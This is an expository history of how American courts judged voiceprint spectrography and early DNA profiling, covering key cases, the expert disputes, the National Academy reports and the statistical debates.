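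Kersta claimed that voiceprints were as accurate as fingerprints, but under questioning he conceded that his opinion was subjective, that he was not offering it as scientific fact, and that he thought he was the only person who could yet do the work. The prosecution's other two experts had never operated a sound spectrograph. Seven experts testified for the defense, including the Bell colleague who had suggested the research to Kersta. Peter Ladefoged, a phonetics professor, objected that picking one person out of 123 Bell employees was no basis for picking one man out of an unknown number of people in Watts.

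The trial judge remarked that Kersta was "pulling himself up by his own boot straps", but let the jury hear him. The jury convicted King of one count of arson. The appeals court reversed, holding that without independent support for Kersta's opinion, a court could accept it only "on faith".

By then speech scientists had objected. In 1966 the speech committee of the Acoustical Society of America adopted a resolution expressing concern that courts were admitting voiceprints based on claims nobody had scientifically evaluated. The committee then asked six of its members to review the subject. In *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms*, Denes, Bolt and colleagues (1970) concluded that the available results could not establish the method's reliability, and said they believed most scientists who knew about speech agreed.

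The courts that admitted voiceprints in 1966 and 1967 acted too soon. The only favorable figures came from the man selling the machine, and he had not published enough for anyone to check them.

### Tosi's experiment

The Michigan State Police obtained a federal grant to find out whether the method could work. Oscar Tosi, a professor of audiology and speech sciences at Michigan State University, ran the main experiment from 1968 to 1970, and it was far better than anything Kersta had done.

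Tosi's team drew 250 speakers at random from about 25,000 male students. Each recorded nine words, spoken alone, in a fixed sentence and in varying sentences, and came back for a second session. The team also used three kinds of transmission. It hired 29 examiners through newspaper advertisements and university departments, gave them about a month of training, and had them work alone or in groups of two or three. They examined only the charts, without hearing the voices. In closed trials they knew that the unknown speaker was among the known speakers, while in open trials he might not be. They completed 34,992 trials.

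In the first half, with all nine words to compare, the examiners were wrong in 8.9 percent of trials. They picked the wrong speaker in 4.3 percent and missed a real match in 4.6 percent. These averages mix easy and hard conditions, and the differences between conditions matter more:

- Errors more than doubled when the two recordings came from different sessions.
- They also more than doubled when the words came from varying sentences instead of being spoken alone.
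- The figure for false identifications that courts usually quoted was 6.3 percent, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Williams* (1978).
- That figure fell to 2.4 percent after Tosi removed the comparisons his examiners had marked as doubtful.

Police cases nearly always have the features that raised the error rate in the experiment. The threatening call and the suspect's sample are recorded on different days, and the caller does not recite isolated words. The experiment also left out women, disguised voices and speakers under stress. A false identification rate of 6.3 percent, about one in sixteen, is low enough to help police decide whom to investigate but alarming if the voice is the main evidence of guilt.

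Tosi argued, plausibly, that professionals would do better than these rates because they could listen to the voices, take their time and decline to answer when unsure. But Bolt's group replied in 1973 that he had no data on how often professionals erred or on how much caution and listening helped. The group also noticed that his panels often disagreed with each other about the same charts. Unless someone could say what made two charts match, there was no way to predict how the next examiner would decide.

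### Why courts took it as vindication

Judges had complained that Kersta was one man with a private method. Now they had Tosi's university study, which was federally funded, included tens of thousands of trials and reported a false identification rate in the single digits. The results also impressed Ladefoged, a prominent critic who had testified for King, and he began to testify for the other side.

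Minnesota's supreme court allowed voiceprints in 1971, in a dispute about an arrest warrant, and said they ought to be admissible at least to support an identification by ear. Two Florida appeals courts followed in 1972, in cases where other evidence already pointed to the defendant. In *United States v. Raymond* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia went further and admitted a voiceprint at a trial for shooting a police officer. Four state appellate courts soon cited *Raymond*. Jones saw a snowball effect, in which each court relied on the last one without re-examining the science.

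Courts also rarely heard from experts who doubted the technique. Ernest Nash, the Michigan police lieutenant who performed many of these comparisons, testified in 1973 that nobody had opposed him on reliability in about 80 percent of the 25 cases that admitted voiceprint testimony. Prosecutors could fly in an expert, but most defendants couldn't afford one. In *Hodo v. Superior Court* (1973), Tosi told a California court that everyone familiar with the technique accepted it. The defense called nobody to contradict him, and the court concluded that most skeptics had become believers.

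Ladefoged's support for voiceprints was lukewarm. In 1971 he told the President's science adviser that he was cautiously reconsidering his position, that nobody knew the probable error rate in the general population, and that there had almost certainly been one wrong identification already. In that case, Kersta had matched a New York police inspector's voice to a recorded call to a known gambler, and the department demoted the inspector for being evasive when he said he didn't remember the call. Six months later, the inspector and his lawyer found a former detective who agreed to record his voice, and Kersta's laboratory matched that voice to the same call. In May 1972, Ladefoged told Jones that he had been wrong to testify that scientists generally accepted the method. Colleagues had reprimanded him for that testimony.

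### Addison and Kelly

The Raymond ruling reached the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Frye* half a century earlier. In *United States v. Addison* (1974), the judges held that the trial court had concentrated on whether Nash's conclusion was reliable when it should have asked whether scientists generally accepted his technique. Scientists plainly did not generally accept it, and another phonetics professor had testified that absolute identifications from spectrograms were "dangerous and irresponsible".

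The D.C. Circuit also gave a practical reason for the general acceptance test, and it fits the voiceprint cases well. If a technique is generally accepted, enough experts will understand it that an opponent can find one to examine the work. Very few experts understood voiceprints, and most of them worked for the police.

The court still let the convictions stand. It called the error harmless because the wounded sergeant had arrested both men eleven days before the shooting and recognized them immediately.

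In *Kelly*, the voiceprint mattered much more. Someone had made threatening phone calls to extort money, and the police had trouble working out which of several men named Robert Kelly was responsible. Nash matched the defendant's voice to the tapes. He was also the only witness on whether scientists accepted the method. California's highest court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 1976 and gave three reasons:

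- One witness can probably never speak for a whole scientific community.
- Nash had "virtually built his career" on the technique, so he might not describe its critics fairly.
- He was an experienced technician, but not a scientist in regular contact with other scientists.

Nash had trained under Kersta, helped Tosi design his study, and prepared or reviewed 180,000 spectrograms. The people who know a new technique best are often the ones who developed it, and a rule barring their testimony would keep out good methods as well as bad ones. But the Supreme Court of California doubted Nash's ability to report what other people thought of voice comparison, not his ability to explain how he did it. He said that users of the technique considered it extremely reliable, but admitted that these users were mainly examiners connected with government agencies. If acceptance by a technique's users were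 enough, the polygraph would have been admissible too, since its operators generally accept it.

The court suggested that trial judges who hear only from supporters should ask about opposition and, if necessary, call critics to testify. It also said that courts could admit voiceprints in the future if the proof improved. This was a sensible way to exclude a technique that might improve, though it left prosecutors free to try again with a stronger witness.

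### Why other courts disagreed

Several courts looked at much the same evidence and admitted voiceprints. The supreme court of Massachusetts did so in 1975 after a long hearing with both Tosi and Nash, and the Fourth and Sixth Circuits upheld decisions to admit them that year. The best defense of admitting voiceprints is the 1978 ruling in Williams, a case in which a man accused of selling heroin objected to a match between his voice and two recorded calls.

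His lawyers listed 17 scientists against courtroom use and 10 in favor. The Second Circuit replied that judges should not decide by counting the scientists on each side or leave the decision to scientists. It looked instead at the error rate, the standards examiners followed and the care they took, much as the Supreme Court would tell all federal judges to do fifteen years later in *Daubert*. Tosi had found a low rate of false identifications, and the examiners' professional association required ten matching points. The examiner in this case had made positive identifications in only 8 percent of his 200 cases. Jurors could also hear the tapes and look at the charts.

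These were the right subjects to ask about, but the answers were weak. Ten matching points is a weak standard unless someone has shown that ten is enough, and Kersta had wanted 16 or 20. An examiner who makes only about 16 positive identifications in 200 cases is cautious, but that doesn't show how many of the 16 were correct.

The court also believed that errors would tend to favor the defendant, because a bad recording or a change in the speaker's mood would usually make two charts look different. Tosi's data gave a reason to doubt this. The share of false identifications rose when people were recorded in separate sessions. Bolt's group had pointed out in 1973 that this should not have happened if examiners applied a constant standard, and that Tosi had no explanation for it.

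Admitting voiceprints in 1972 was easier to excuse than admitting them in 1978. In 1972 a judge could find one large favorable study and no published analysis of it, although the 1970 warning was in print. By 1978 an analysis of the study had been available for five years, and the FBI had asked for an independent review.

### The National Academy's study

The FBI had watched the use of voiceprints spread while scientists and courts contradicted each other, and in March 1976 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the practice, its reliability and its use as evidence. A committee of eight experts in speech science, engineering and law published its report in February 1979. Bruce Koenig of the FBI summarized the report for police readers in *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study*.

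The committee agreed that people could learn something about a speaker's identity by listening and by looking at spectrograms. But it found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, the recordings, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the combinations of these conditions that occur in real life. Courts and legislatures therefore lacked an adequate basis for judging reliability, and error rates quoted in particular cases were not much better than informed guesses.

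The committee took no position on admissibility. It said that scientists could estimate an error rate, but whether that rate was low enough for a trial was a question of values. It also said that if a court admitted voice identification, someone had to explain its limits clearly to the judge or jury, and warned that this might be impossible or very expensive. The committee recommended national standards and certification for examiners. It found that the association whose ten-point rule had impressed the Second Circuit lacked the broad membership a certifying body needs.

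This advice was scientifically careful but gave courts less help than they needed, because judges could use it to support either ruling. They could cite the missing error rates to exclude voiceprints, or cite the committee's neutrality to admit them and promise to warn the jury.

### The slow retreat

The FBI set its own policy. Its examiners would compare voices to guide investigations by federal, state and local police, but would not testify. This was reasonable because, although a wrong lead wastes detectives' time, they can test it against other evidence before anyone goes to prison.

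Courts took longer. Thomas (1981), in *Voiceprint*, reviewed the studies again and found that they still did not establish accuracy in realistic investigations. Yet Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which 22 admitted voiceprint evidence and 15 excluded it. Precedent partly explains this. *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, stated that most courts had ruled in favor of admission and that *Daubert* cast doubt on *Addison*. The FBI, part of the same department, still wouldn't testify about voiceprints.

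Supporters could also cite Koenig's 1986 survey of 2,000 comparisons that FBI examiners made in actual cases. The examiners reached a decision in only about a third of them, and the known error rates for those decisions were below 1 percent.

The FBI survey counted only errors that had come to light, so it was not a validation study. To check a match, the FBI usually had to rely on a confession, a conviction or other evidence from the investigators, as with the polygraph's field data. A wrong match might have helped to produce the guilty plea that confirmed it. The Michigan police had the same problem with their 105 positive identifications from 1967 to 1970. Only about 80 ended in a confession or a conviction on other evidence, which left about 25 that nobody could check even in this loose way. The FBI survey makes it unlikely that its examiners were constantly contradicted by other evidence,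 but it cannot provide the error rate that the National Academy had found missing.

*Daubert* eventually worked against the method, contrary to the prosecutors' manual. Alaska's supreme court admitted a voiceprint under that test in 1999, but in *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas excluded the defense's spectrographic comparison after an extensive hearing. One examiner in the case had trained under Tosi. Examiners could by then choose among seven conclusions, from identification to elimination, but the judge found that the error rates were still unknown and varied widely with conditions.

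Morrison and Thompson found no reported case after *Angleton* in which the spectrographic method survived a *Daubert* challenge. Courts in Louisiana, Vermont and even Michigan excluded it. That settled how courts treated the method about 24 years after the National Academy's report, and more than 30 years after Bolt's group first warned about it.

### Automatic speaker recognition

The Michigan report predicted in the early 1970s that machines might be the most promising way to recognize speakers. In six studies, early systems were right 89 to 95 percent of the time, which was often no better than people, but later systems are much better.

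An automatic system uses software, instead of a person reading a chart, to compare two recordings. The software measures the sound in each recording many times a second, reduces the measurements to a set of numbers, and calculates how similar the recordings are. It can then estimate how often recordings of different people are that similar, using speakers from the relevant population and recordings of comparable quality, and can report the result as a likelihood ratio. People still have to choose the comparison speakers and check that the recordings are suitable, and a bad choice can ruin the result. But researchers can test the same system on thousands of pairs whose true answers they know, which they could never do with Kersta's visual judgments.

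Lab Manager describes a test that used conditions from an actual case. The unknown voice was on a telephone call with office noise, and the known voice came from a police interview in an echoing room. The automatic system did better than each of the 226 listeners. The test covered only one set of conditions, so it doesn't validate automatic systems in general, but it undermines a common reason for doing without experts. In 2013, for example, a federal judge in Puerto Rico excluded a voice expert partly because jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices themselves.

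American judges have had few chances to rule on the newer technology. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case, *United States v. Ahmed*, offered an expert who combined an automatic system with listening and acoustic measurements. The court held a long *Daubert* hearing, but the case ended in a plea before the judge ruled. Morrison, who had advised one of the defendants, later wrote with Thompson that the court could not simply reject the testimony by citing *Angleton*, because the method was fundamentally different.

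The prosecution of Nate Libby, a dock worker in Maine, also ended in a plea. In December 2020, a hoax distress call led the Coast Guard to search for a sinking boat. Accurso recounts in *Digital Voiceprinting Is Not Ready for Court* that an investigator secretly recorded Libby and a coworker and sent the recordings to Rita Singh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Singh used AI programs and concluded that Libby had made the call. He was sentenced to time served and three years of supervised release, and ordered to pay $17,500.

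Accurso mainly objects that the comparison apparently included only two men, whose voices were clearly different. If Libby sounded more like the caller than his coworker did, that would not show how many other men sounded just as similar. Ladefoged had made nearly the same point about Watts in 1966. Better software doesn't solve this problem, because the strength of a match depends on who else could have been speaking. Because of the plea, no jury had to weigh the analysis, although it had already helped prosecutors obtain an indictment.

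Some of the resistance to automatic systems probably comes from the older method's reputation. The FBI replaced spectrograms with automatic systems in 2011 but still used the results only for investigations, and a speech expert quoted by Accurso says FBI witnesses have often testified against admitting voice evidence. Still, the court in *Ahmed* gave the new method a full hearing, which suggests that an expert can overcome its association with voiceprints. It is harder to show how often the system is wrong for recordings like the ones in the case and speakers like the defendant. Courts that insist on this are asking for evidence that Kersta never supplied and that is much easier to produce with an automatic system.

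## DNA profiling, 1987 to 1996: admitted, challenged and settled by standards

DNA profiling reached the courts with scientific backing that voiceprints never had. Geneticists already used the same laboratory methods to diagnose diseases and map genes, and nobody doubted that people differ in their DNA. But courts still had to decide whether a crime laboratory could get a reliable result from an old bloodstain, and how much a match proved.

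One of the first investigations to use DNA profiling cleared a suspect. *Pitchfork*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides on forensic genetics, describes the rape and murder of two 15-year-old girls in Leicestershire, England, in 1983 and 1986. Richard Buckland, a 17-year-old with learning difficulties, confessed to the second murder. Alec Jeffreys of the University of Leicester compared Buckland's blood with semen from both crimes and found that the same man had killed both girls and that he wasn't Buckland. Police then asked 5,000 local men for samples. Colin Pitchfork got a colleague to give blood in his place, but a woman overheard the colleague talking about it in a pub. Police arrested Pitchfork in September 1987, and his DNA matched.

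### From a bloodstain to a number

The early method took several weeks. At certain sites on the chromosomes, a short stretch of DNA repeats many times in a row, and the number of repeats varies greatly from person to person. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) explains how analysts turned this variation into a profile:

- An enzyme cuts the DNA into fragments at fixed points, so someone with more repeats at a site has a longer fragment there.
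- The analyst places the fragments at one end of a slab of gel and applies an electric field. Short fragments travel farther than long ones.
- The analyst transfers the sorted fragments to a nylon sheet and adds a radioactive probe, a piece of DNA that sticks only to fragments from one site.
- X-ray film darkens wherever the probe has stuck. Each dark band shows the length of a fragment, and most people have two bands per site, one from each parent.
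- The analyst washes off the probe and repeats the last two steps for other sites, usually four or more in all.

The analyst then compares the suspect's bands with those from the crime scene. Measurements vary slightly even between two samples from the same person, so laboratories allow a margin, which at the FBI was 2.5 percent either way. A band measured at 1,000 base pairs (the unit of DNA length) was treated as a range from 975 to 1,025, and two bands matched if their ranges overlapped. A clear mismatch at any site ruled the suspect out.

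If every band matches, the laboratory estimates how rare the profile is. Suppose that at one site, the suspect has one variant that makes up 5 percent of those in the laboratory's database and another that makes up 4 percent. The chance that a random person has both is 2 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 1 in 250. The 2 is there because either parent could have supplied either variant. If the suspect's variants at three other sites are just as common, multiplying the four results gives about 1 in 3.9 billion. This calculation is called the product rule.

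The databases were small. A California appeals court decided two cases together in *People v. Barney* (Chin, 1992). In one of them, the FBI had calculated a profile frequency of 1 in 200 million from a database of about 300 Black people from South Carolina, Miami and Texas.

An exclusion doesn't require this arithmetic, because two properly tested samples with different profiles came from different people, however common either profile is. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) therefore concluded that laboratories could use a new DNA test to exclude suspects as soon as it was technically sound, but couldn't interpret a match until they knew how common the profiles were.

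### Two ways for a match to mislead

Samples from two different people can appear to match because the laboratory made a mistake or because the two people happen to share a profile. Scientists and lawyers argued about both possibilities. The two problems needed different solutions, because better laboratory work could reduce mix-ups of test tubes, but showing how rare a profile is required better population statistics.

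The 1992 National Research Council committee gave the example of a profile shared by one person in a million and a laboratory that had made one error in 500 tests. It wanted jurors to hear both figures. If the error was a false match, a mistake by that laboratory is roughly 2,000 times as likely as a coincidental match, so a profile ten times rarer would hardly reduce the overall risk of matching the wrong person.

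In 1987 and 1988, California's association of crime laboratory directors tested three commercial DNA laboratories. One reported a false match in each of its first two rounds of 50 samples. The first occurred because someone had loaded a sample incorrectly, and the second because a contaminated chemical had mixed the DNA. Another laboratory made one error in its first 50 samples.

### Quick admission

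Few courts heard about such errors at first. In *Andrews v. State* (1988), a Florida appeals court approved DNA evidence in a rape case. By mid-1989, at least nine states had admitted DNA evidence at trial. In *People v. Castro* (1989), Judge Gerald Sheindlin knew of no reported case that had excluded it under *Frye*. Defense lawyers rarely challenged it. Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017) attributes this to how impressive the technique was, the enormous odds that laboratories quoted, lawyers' ignorance of what could go wrong, and the cost of experts.

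Some judges also mistakenly believed that DNA tests could not give a wrong answer. Two New York trial courts reasoned that a badly performed test would produce no result, and the Florida court had said something similar. But contamination can add bands to the film and decay can remove them, so a bad test may produce a picture that looks readable.

Several legislatures made DNA evidence admissible by statute, including Maryland's and Minnesota's in 1989 and Virginia's in 1990, before any national scientific body had reported on the technique. Such a statute can spare prosecutors from proving to a judge in every case that DNA profiling works, but it doesn't show that a laboratory did a particular test properly. Minnesota's supreme court still excluded some DNA evidence in this period, as did the highest courts of Georgia and Massachusetts.

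The early rulings were right about the basic science but premature about almost everything else. A diligent judge in 1988 could have found decades of support for the theory and good reasons to trust a result that excluded a suspect. But forensic laboratories had been tested very little, with some unfavorable results, and there was no good evidence for odds of hundreds of millions to one against a coincidental match.

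### People v. Castro

In February 1987, someone stabbed Vilma Ponce, who was pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter to death in their Bronx apartment. Ponce's partner had seen a man leaving the building covered in blood. He failed to pick Joseph Castro, a local handyman, out of a set of photographs but later identified him. Two weeks earlier, Castro had helped install a lock on the apartment door that didn't work. Detectives noticed what looked like dried blood on Castro's watch. He said the blood was his own.

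Lifecodes, a private laboratory, reported that the blood matched Ponce's. King writes in *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge To Credibility* that the laboratory put the odds against a chance match at about 100 million to one.

In late 1988, Castro's lawyers, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, attended a meeting on forensic DNA that Lifecodes had helped to pay for, at the Banbury Center on Long Island. They discussed the evidence there with Eric Lander, a mathematician and geneticist, and Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist and prosecution witness. Scheck later told the Academy of Achievement that Lander realized as soon as he saw the data that the laboratory had not done the right validation studies.

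The hearing on the DNA evidence lasted twelve weeks and filled about 5,000 pages of transcript. It exposed several serious errors:

- At one site, Ponce's sample had three bands, but the blood on the watch had those three and two more. Lifecodes thought the extra bands were probably bacterial. Its own tests for bacterial DNA failed to detect them, and if they were human, the blood was not Ponce's.
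- At another site, both samples had a single band. The DNA on the watch had decayed, so a second band might have disappeared, and the laboratory had not run the test that would have checked.
- Lifecodes used a contaminated probe.
- It tried to determine the sex of the person who had left the blood without running known male and female samples alongside it.
- It declared matches by eye, then used a different rule to count similar bands in its database.

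The last error affects the odds directly. If a laboratory accepts a loose match between two samples but counts only close matches when it searches its database, it will make a profile look rarer than it is.

Some of the expert witnesses then met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement saying that the flaws invalidated the match. Roberts and Carl Dobkin, who had testified for the prosecution that DNA identification was reliable, returned as defense witnesses and said the results at the site with the extra bands were inconclusive. The prosecution conceded that it could not use the match.

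In August 1989, Sheindlin found that scientists generally accepted both the theory of DNA identification and techniques that could produce reliable results, but that Lifecodes had not carried out those techniques properly in this case. He therefore excluded the evidence that the blood on Castro's watch was Ponce's. He admitted the evidence that it was not Castro's, which contradicted Castro's account and which no expert disputed. Castro pleaded guilty before trial, so no jury heard the evidence.

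One step in the ruling is unconvincing. Lander and another defense expert had said that forensic DNA testing would be able to give reliable results in about six months. Sheindlin reasoned that since nobody had proposed new tests, the existing ones must already be reliable. But laboratories might have needed those six months to start using the existing tests properly.

Sheindlin's third question had more practical value. The *Frye* test covers a technique in general, and a laboratory can apply a good technique badly. He suggested that anyone offering DNA evidence should first hand over the films, laboratory notebooks, quality control results and population data, and an account of any contamination or errors. Only a minority of courts made his third question a condition of admissibility, while most treated laboratory mistakes as affecting the weight of the evidence.

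Voiceprint examiners had seldom faced opposing experts, but thousands of biologists could read a DNA film. Their careers didn't depend on the use of DNA evidence in court, which probably made it easier for Roberts and Dobkin to change sides.

### The quarrel over population statistics

Lander also criticized the reported odds of a coincidental match, citing in a 1989 *Nature* article a report that put them at 1 in 738 trillion on the basis of only four DNA sites. The calculation assumed that variants were independent, meaning that having one did not make a person more or less likely to have any other.

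The 1992 National Research Council committee used hair, eye and skin color to show how multiplying the frequencies of separate traits can mislead. If a tenth of Europeans have blond hair, a tenth have blue eyes and a tenth have fair skin, multiplying gives one in a thousand with all three. The true figure is probably higher, because the traits tend to occur together in people of Nordic descent. DNA variants could cluster in the same way if people married mostly within their own ethnic group. A database labeled "Hispanic" or "Caucasian" would then average over groups that differed, and a profile that was rare overall might be fairly common in the suspect's own community.

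Lander found signs of this in Lifecodes' data. If Hispanic people had mixed freely, about 4 percent of them should have inherited the same variant from both parents at each of two sites, but the data showed 17 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. This evidence was weaker than it looked. Analysts infer two identical variants from a single band, but two bands of nearly equal length can look like one, and a faint band may not show up at all.

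In 1991, *Science* published the two best-known statements of the disagreement. Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued that each racial category contained subgroups with different frequencies, that nobody could predict how large the differences were at a given site, and that researchers had studied too few subgroups to know. Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd accepted that subgroups might exist but thought the available data showed little effect on the final figure.

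Both sides could defend their positions because the data did not settle the matter. In the FBI's database, no two people matched at all five sites tested. The closest match in 7.6 million comparisons was a single pair that matched at three sites. This was good evidence that full matches were rare, but 7.6 million comparisons were too few to confirm a frequency of 1 in 200 million.

Researchers had also searched large mixed samples for the statistical traces that subgroups would leave, and found none. The committee showed that this was weak evidence against subgroups. In an extreme example it constructed, researchers would need nearly 1,200 people to detect two subgroups from a mixed sample, but only 22 if they sampled each group directly. Lewontin and Hartl were therefore right that more data were needed, although Chakraborty and Kidd's guess about the result turned out to be better.

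Relatives were a simpler problem that got less attention. The committee estimated that two siblings have up to about a 1 percent chance of matching at four sites, so odds of billions to one mean very little if the defendant's brother is a plausible suspect.

### The ceiling principle

Without deciding who was right, the committee assumed that subgroups might matter and looked for a calculation that would still be fair to the defendant. Under its "ceiling principle", researchers would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 fairly homogeneous populations. Whatever the defendant's ethnic background, the laboratory would take the highest frequency found in any of these populations for each variant in a profile, or 5 percent if that was higher, and then multiply the frequencies as before.

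Until those samples existed, laboratories were to use an interim version with a floor of 10 percent. They would also adjust the frequencies in existing databases upward to allow for sampling error. In the earlier example, with variants at 5 and 4 percent, and assuming that neither the adjustment nor another population pushes either variant above the floor, the results are:

| Method | Frequencies used | One site | Four sites |
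|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 5% and 4% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 3.9 billion |
| Ceiling principle, 5% floor | 5% and 5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Interim version, 10% floor | 10% and 10% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6.25 million |

The interim version makes the profile look 625 times more common, but 1 in 6 million is still very strong evidence. If that isn't enough, a laboratory with sufficient DNA can test another site. The committee relied heavily on this point, since a cautious estimate does little harm when an analyst can usually get more information from the same stain.

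Critics objected that the floors had no firm basis in genetics. Lempert, who had served on the committee, conceded in *DNA, Science and the Law* (1993) that the principle mixed science with values, which made it vulnerable to scientific criticism. But he thought the mixture arguably made it better suited to court than the ordinary calculation. The principle was meant to ensure that any error favored the defendant, and geneticists have no special authority on how far a court should go to protect an innocent person from conviction.

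### How a compromise kept evidence out

The committee had said that courts should keep using DNA evidence while laboratories improved, but some courts stopped admitting it. In jurisdictions that followed *Frye*, judges had to decide whether scientists generally accepted the product rule. The committee had described a "substantial controversy" about the rule, and many judges took those words as proof that it failed the test. The ceiling method was hardly more likely to pass, since it had only just been invented and prominent geneticists were attacking it.

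Courts that excluded the statistics often excluded the match as well. The committee had called a match "meaningless" without a valid estimate of how often it would occur by chance, and many courts agreed. A dispute about whether a profile's frequency was one in millions or one in billions could therefore keep jurors from hearing about the match at all.

*People v. Barney* decided two unrelated appeals four months after the committee's report. In one, the FBI had matched Kevin Howard's blood to stains in the house where his landlady was killed. In the other, a private laboratory had matched Ralph Barney to semen on the clothing of a woman he had kidnapped, and put the odds of a chance match at 1 in 7.8 million. Chin held that scientists accepted the laboratory work and the matching but not the statistics. A year earlier, Stone (1991), in *People v. Axell*, had approved the statistics as well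 for another California appeals court.

The court called the DNA error harmless in both cases and let the convictions stand. Howard had left his wallet and a fingerprint at the scene. Barney had left his wallet in the victim's car, and police found him with a transit ticket worth $2.20, which is what her $3.80 ticket would have been worth after the $1.60 fare to his neighborhood.

### How the dispute ended

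Researchers settled most of the statistical question by collecting data. By 1996 they had DNA frequencies from many parts of the United States and from ancestral populations abroad. A second committee appointed by the National Research Council compared Danes with Swiss, for example, because intermarriage should have made their American descendants more alike than the two European populations. Subgroups differed, but usually too little to change a profile's frequency much.

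In 1994 Lander had already joined a former opponent, Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist who had defended the bureau's methods, in declaring the dispute over. Their *Nature* article, "DNA Fingerprinting Dispute Laid to Rest", supported the ceiling principle as an extremely cautious calculation, but said the 1992 report had not made clear that experts could also give their own best estimates. Their agreement carried weight because Lander had been the best-known critic and a member of the 1992 committee.

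In the DNA Identification Act of 1994, Congress told the FBI to appoint an advisory board, from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences and other organizations, to set standards for DNA testing. Laboratories that did not meet the standards could not get federal development money. A working group of government and private analysts had already written detailed guidelines, and accrediting bodies required audits, records and regular proficiency tests, in which analysts work on samples for which whoever sets the test already knows the correct results.

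The 1992 committee had wanted an independent panel of geneticists and other experts under a science agency such as the National Institutes of Health. Congress instead had the FBI, a major user of DNA evidence, appoint the board. That was a weaker safeguard, although the outside nominations helped. The Act also did not make compliance a condition of admissibility. It improved laboratories through their funding, which let judges continue to treat most mistakes as affecting the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility.

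In May 1996, the second committee dropped the ceiling principle and recommended the product rule with corrections for subgroups. One correction applies when a site shows only one band. If the variant has a frequency of 5 percent, the chance of inheriting it from both parents is 1 in 400, but a second band may have gone undetected. Analysts therefore use 1 in 10, twice the variant's frequency. The committee thought the estimate for a profile would almost always be within a factor of ten of the true figure, so an estimate of 1 in 100 million would almost always mean a true figure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion.

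The second committee handled laboratory error less satisfactorily. It declined to endorse the first committee's advice that jurors should hear each laboratory's error rate, arguing that laboratories fix the causes of past mistakes and that measuring a low error rate would take an enormous number of tests. The argument about testing is fair, since showing with 95 percent confidence that a laboratory makes fewer than one false match in 1,000 comparisons would take about 3,000 comparisons with no false matches.

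The committee preferred to save part of each sample so that the defense could have another laboratory repeat the test. A retest protects a defendant better than an average error rate does, but only if enough material remains and someone pays for the test. Jurors could still hear a precise probability of a coincidental match but no probability of a laboratory error, which was often more likely. Standards and inspection therefore did more than measured error rates to settle the dispute over DNA evidence.

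California's highest court took three more years to accept the ordinary product rule. In *People v. Venegas* (1998) it accepted figures calculated under the interim ceiling method. In *People v. Soto*, Baxter (1999) then held for a unanimous court that scientists generally accepted the ordinary product rule, and that later research had "eclipsed" the dispute behind *Barney*.

DNA mattered much more in *Soto* than in *Barney*. In 1989, a masked man attacked a 78-year-old woman in her home. She thought she recognized the voice of her neighbor, Frank Soto, but she described the attacker as white with light hair, and Soto was Latino with black hair. A stroke left her unable to testify. DNA from semen on her bedspread matched Soto's, with the odds of a chance match at 1 in 189 million, and the jury convicted him of attempted rape.

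As the California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Venegas*, a published appeals ruling of this kind binds later California trials unless scientific opinion materially changes. By the time the treatment of the original method was settled, laboratories were already moving to a newer one, which copies tiny amounts of DNA many times and gives results within a day. Courts accepted it with less trouble, though samples containing DNA from several people later led to new disputes about software.

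### Clearing the innocent

The dispute over statistics never extended to exclusions. According to FBI figures cited by the second National Research Council committee, DNA excluded the named suspect in about a third of the rape cases examined. Most of these suspects never went to trial. The figure shows how often other evidence had pointed to the wrong man, but not how many suspects would have been wrongly convicted without DNA testing, since some would have gone free for other reasons.

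DNA could also correct old verdicts, because laboratories could test stains that police had kept for years. By 1995 more than seventeen convicted people had left prison after such tests. Neufeld and Scheck, who had successfully challenged the DNA evidence in *Castro*, founded the Innocence Project to bring these cases. Banbury Center credits it with 350 exonerations by 2017. Twenty of these people had been on death row, and 46 percent of the cases involved misapplied forensic science. Older techniques that courts had long since stopped questioning had helped convict many of those exonerated.

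New DNA exonerations continue to appear. Forensic Magazine's *2 Men in Prison Since 1994 Exonerated after DNA Testing* reports that a Manhattan judge threw out the murder convictions of Brian Boles and Charles Collins after DNA from the victim's fingernails excluded both men and pointed to someone else.

### Did the litigation help?

Jay Aronson's history *Genetic Witness* (2007) and *Truth Machine* (2008), by the sociologist Michael Lynch and colleagues, both treat the reliability of DNA evidence as something people had to build. Courts, companies, the FBI and outside scientists arrived at shared protocols and statistical conventions by arguing over them. *Truth Machine* emphasizes administration, because written procedures and careful records eventually let courts trust a result without re-examining the science.

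*Castro* supports this account. Lifecodes' errors came out because defense lawyers obtained its films and showed them to scientists with no stake in the company. The government had been slower to ask scientists for help. Lander reported that the National Academy of Sciences had planned a study for 1988 but postponed it when the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, would not fund it. An official told him that scientists had done their part by discovering DNA. The study began in 1989, the year of *Castro*. It's hard to prove that the case prompted the study, but the hearing made the problems very difficult to ignore.

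Courts handled the statistical disputes less well. David Kaye, a law professor, criticized the 1992 report soon after it appeared and wrote in 1993 of a third wave of cases "crashing down upon this battered legal shoreline". He returned to the courts' reaction in *The forensic debut of the NRC's DNA report* (1995). The second National Research Council committee found that many judicial opinions from these years lagged behind the scientific journals. Some courts even considered a shift in scientific opinion irrelevant under *Frye* as long as respected scientists still objected.

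The hearings also took a great deal of time. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge OKs 1st Use of DNA Evidence in County Trial* (1989) describes a California case in which a judge heard experts from around the country on and off for six months before admitting the evidence. Such hearings sometimes found real problems even after the main dispute had faded. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pizarro* recounts how the court sent a case back for a fuller hearing in 1992. The trial court held that hearing in 1998, and it revealed several new questions about the reliability and relevance of the DNA evidence.

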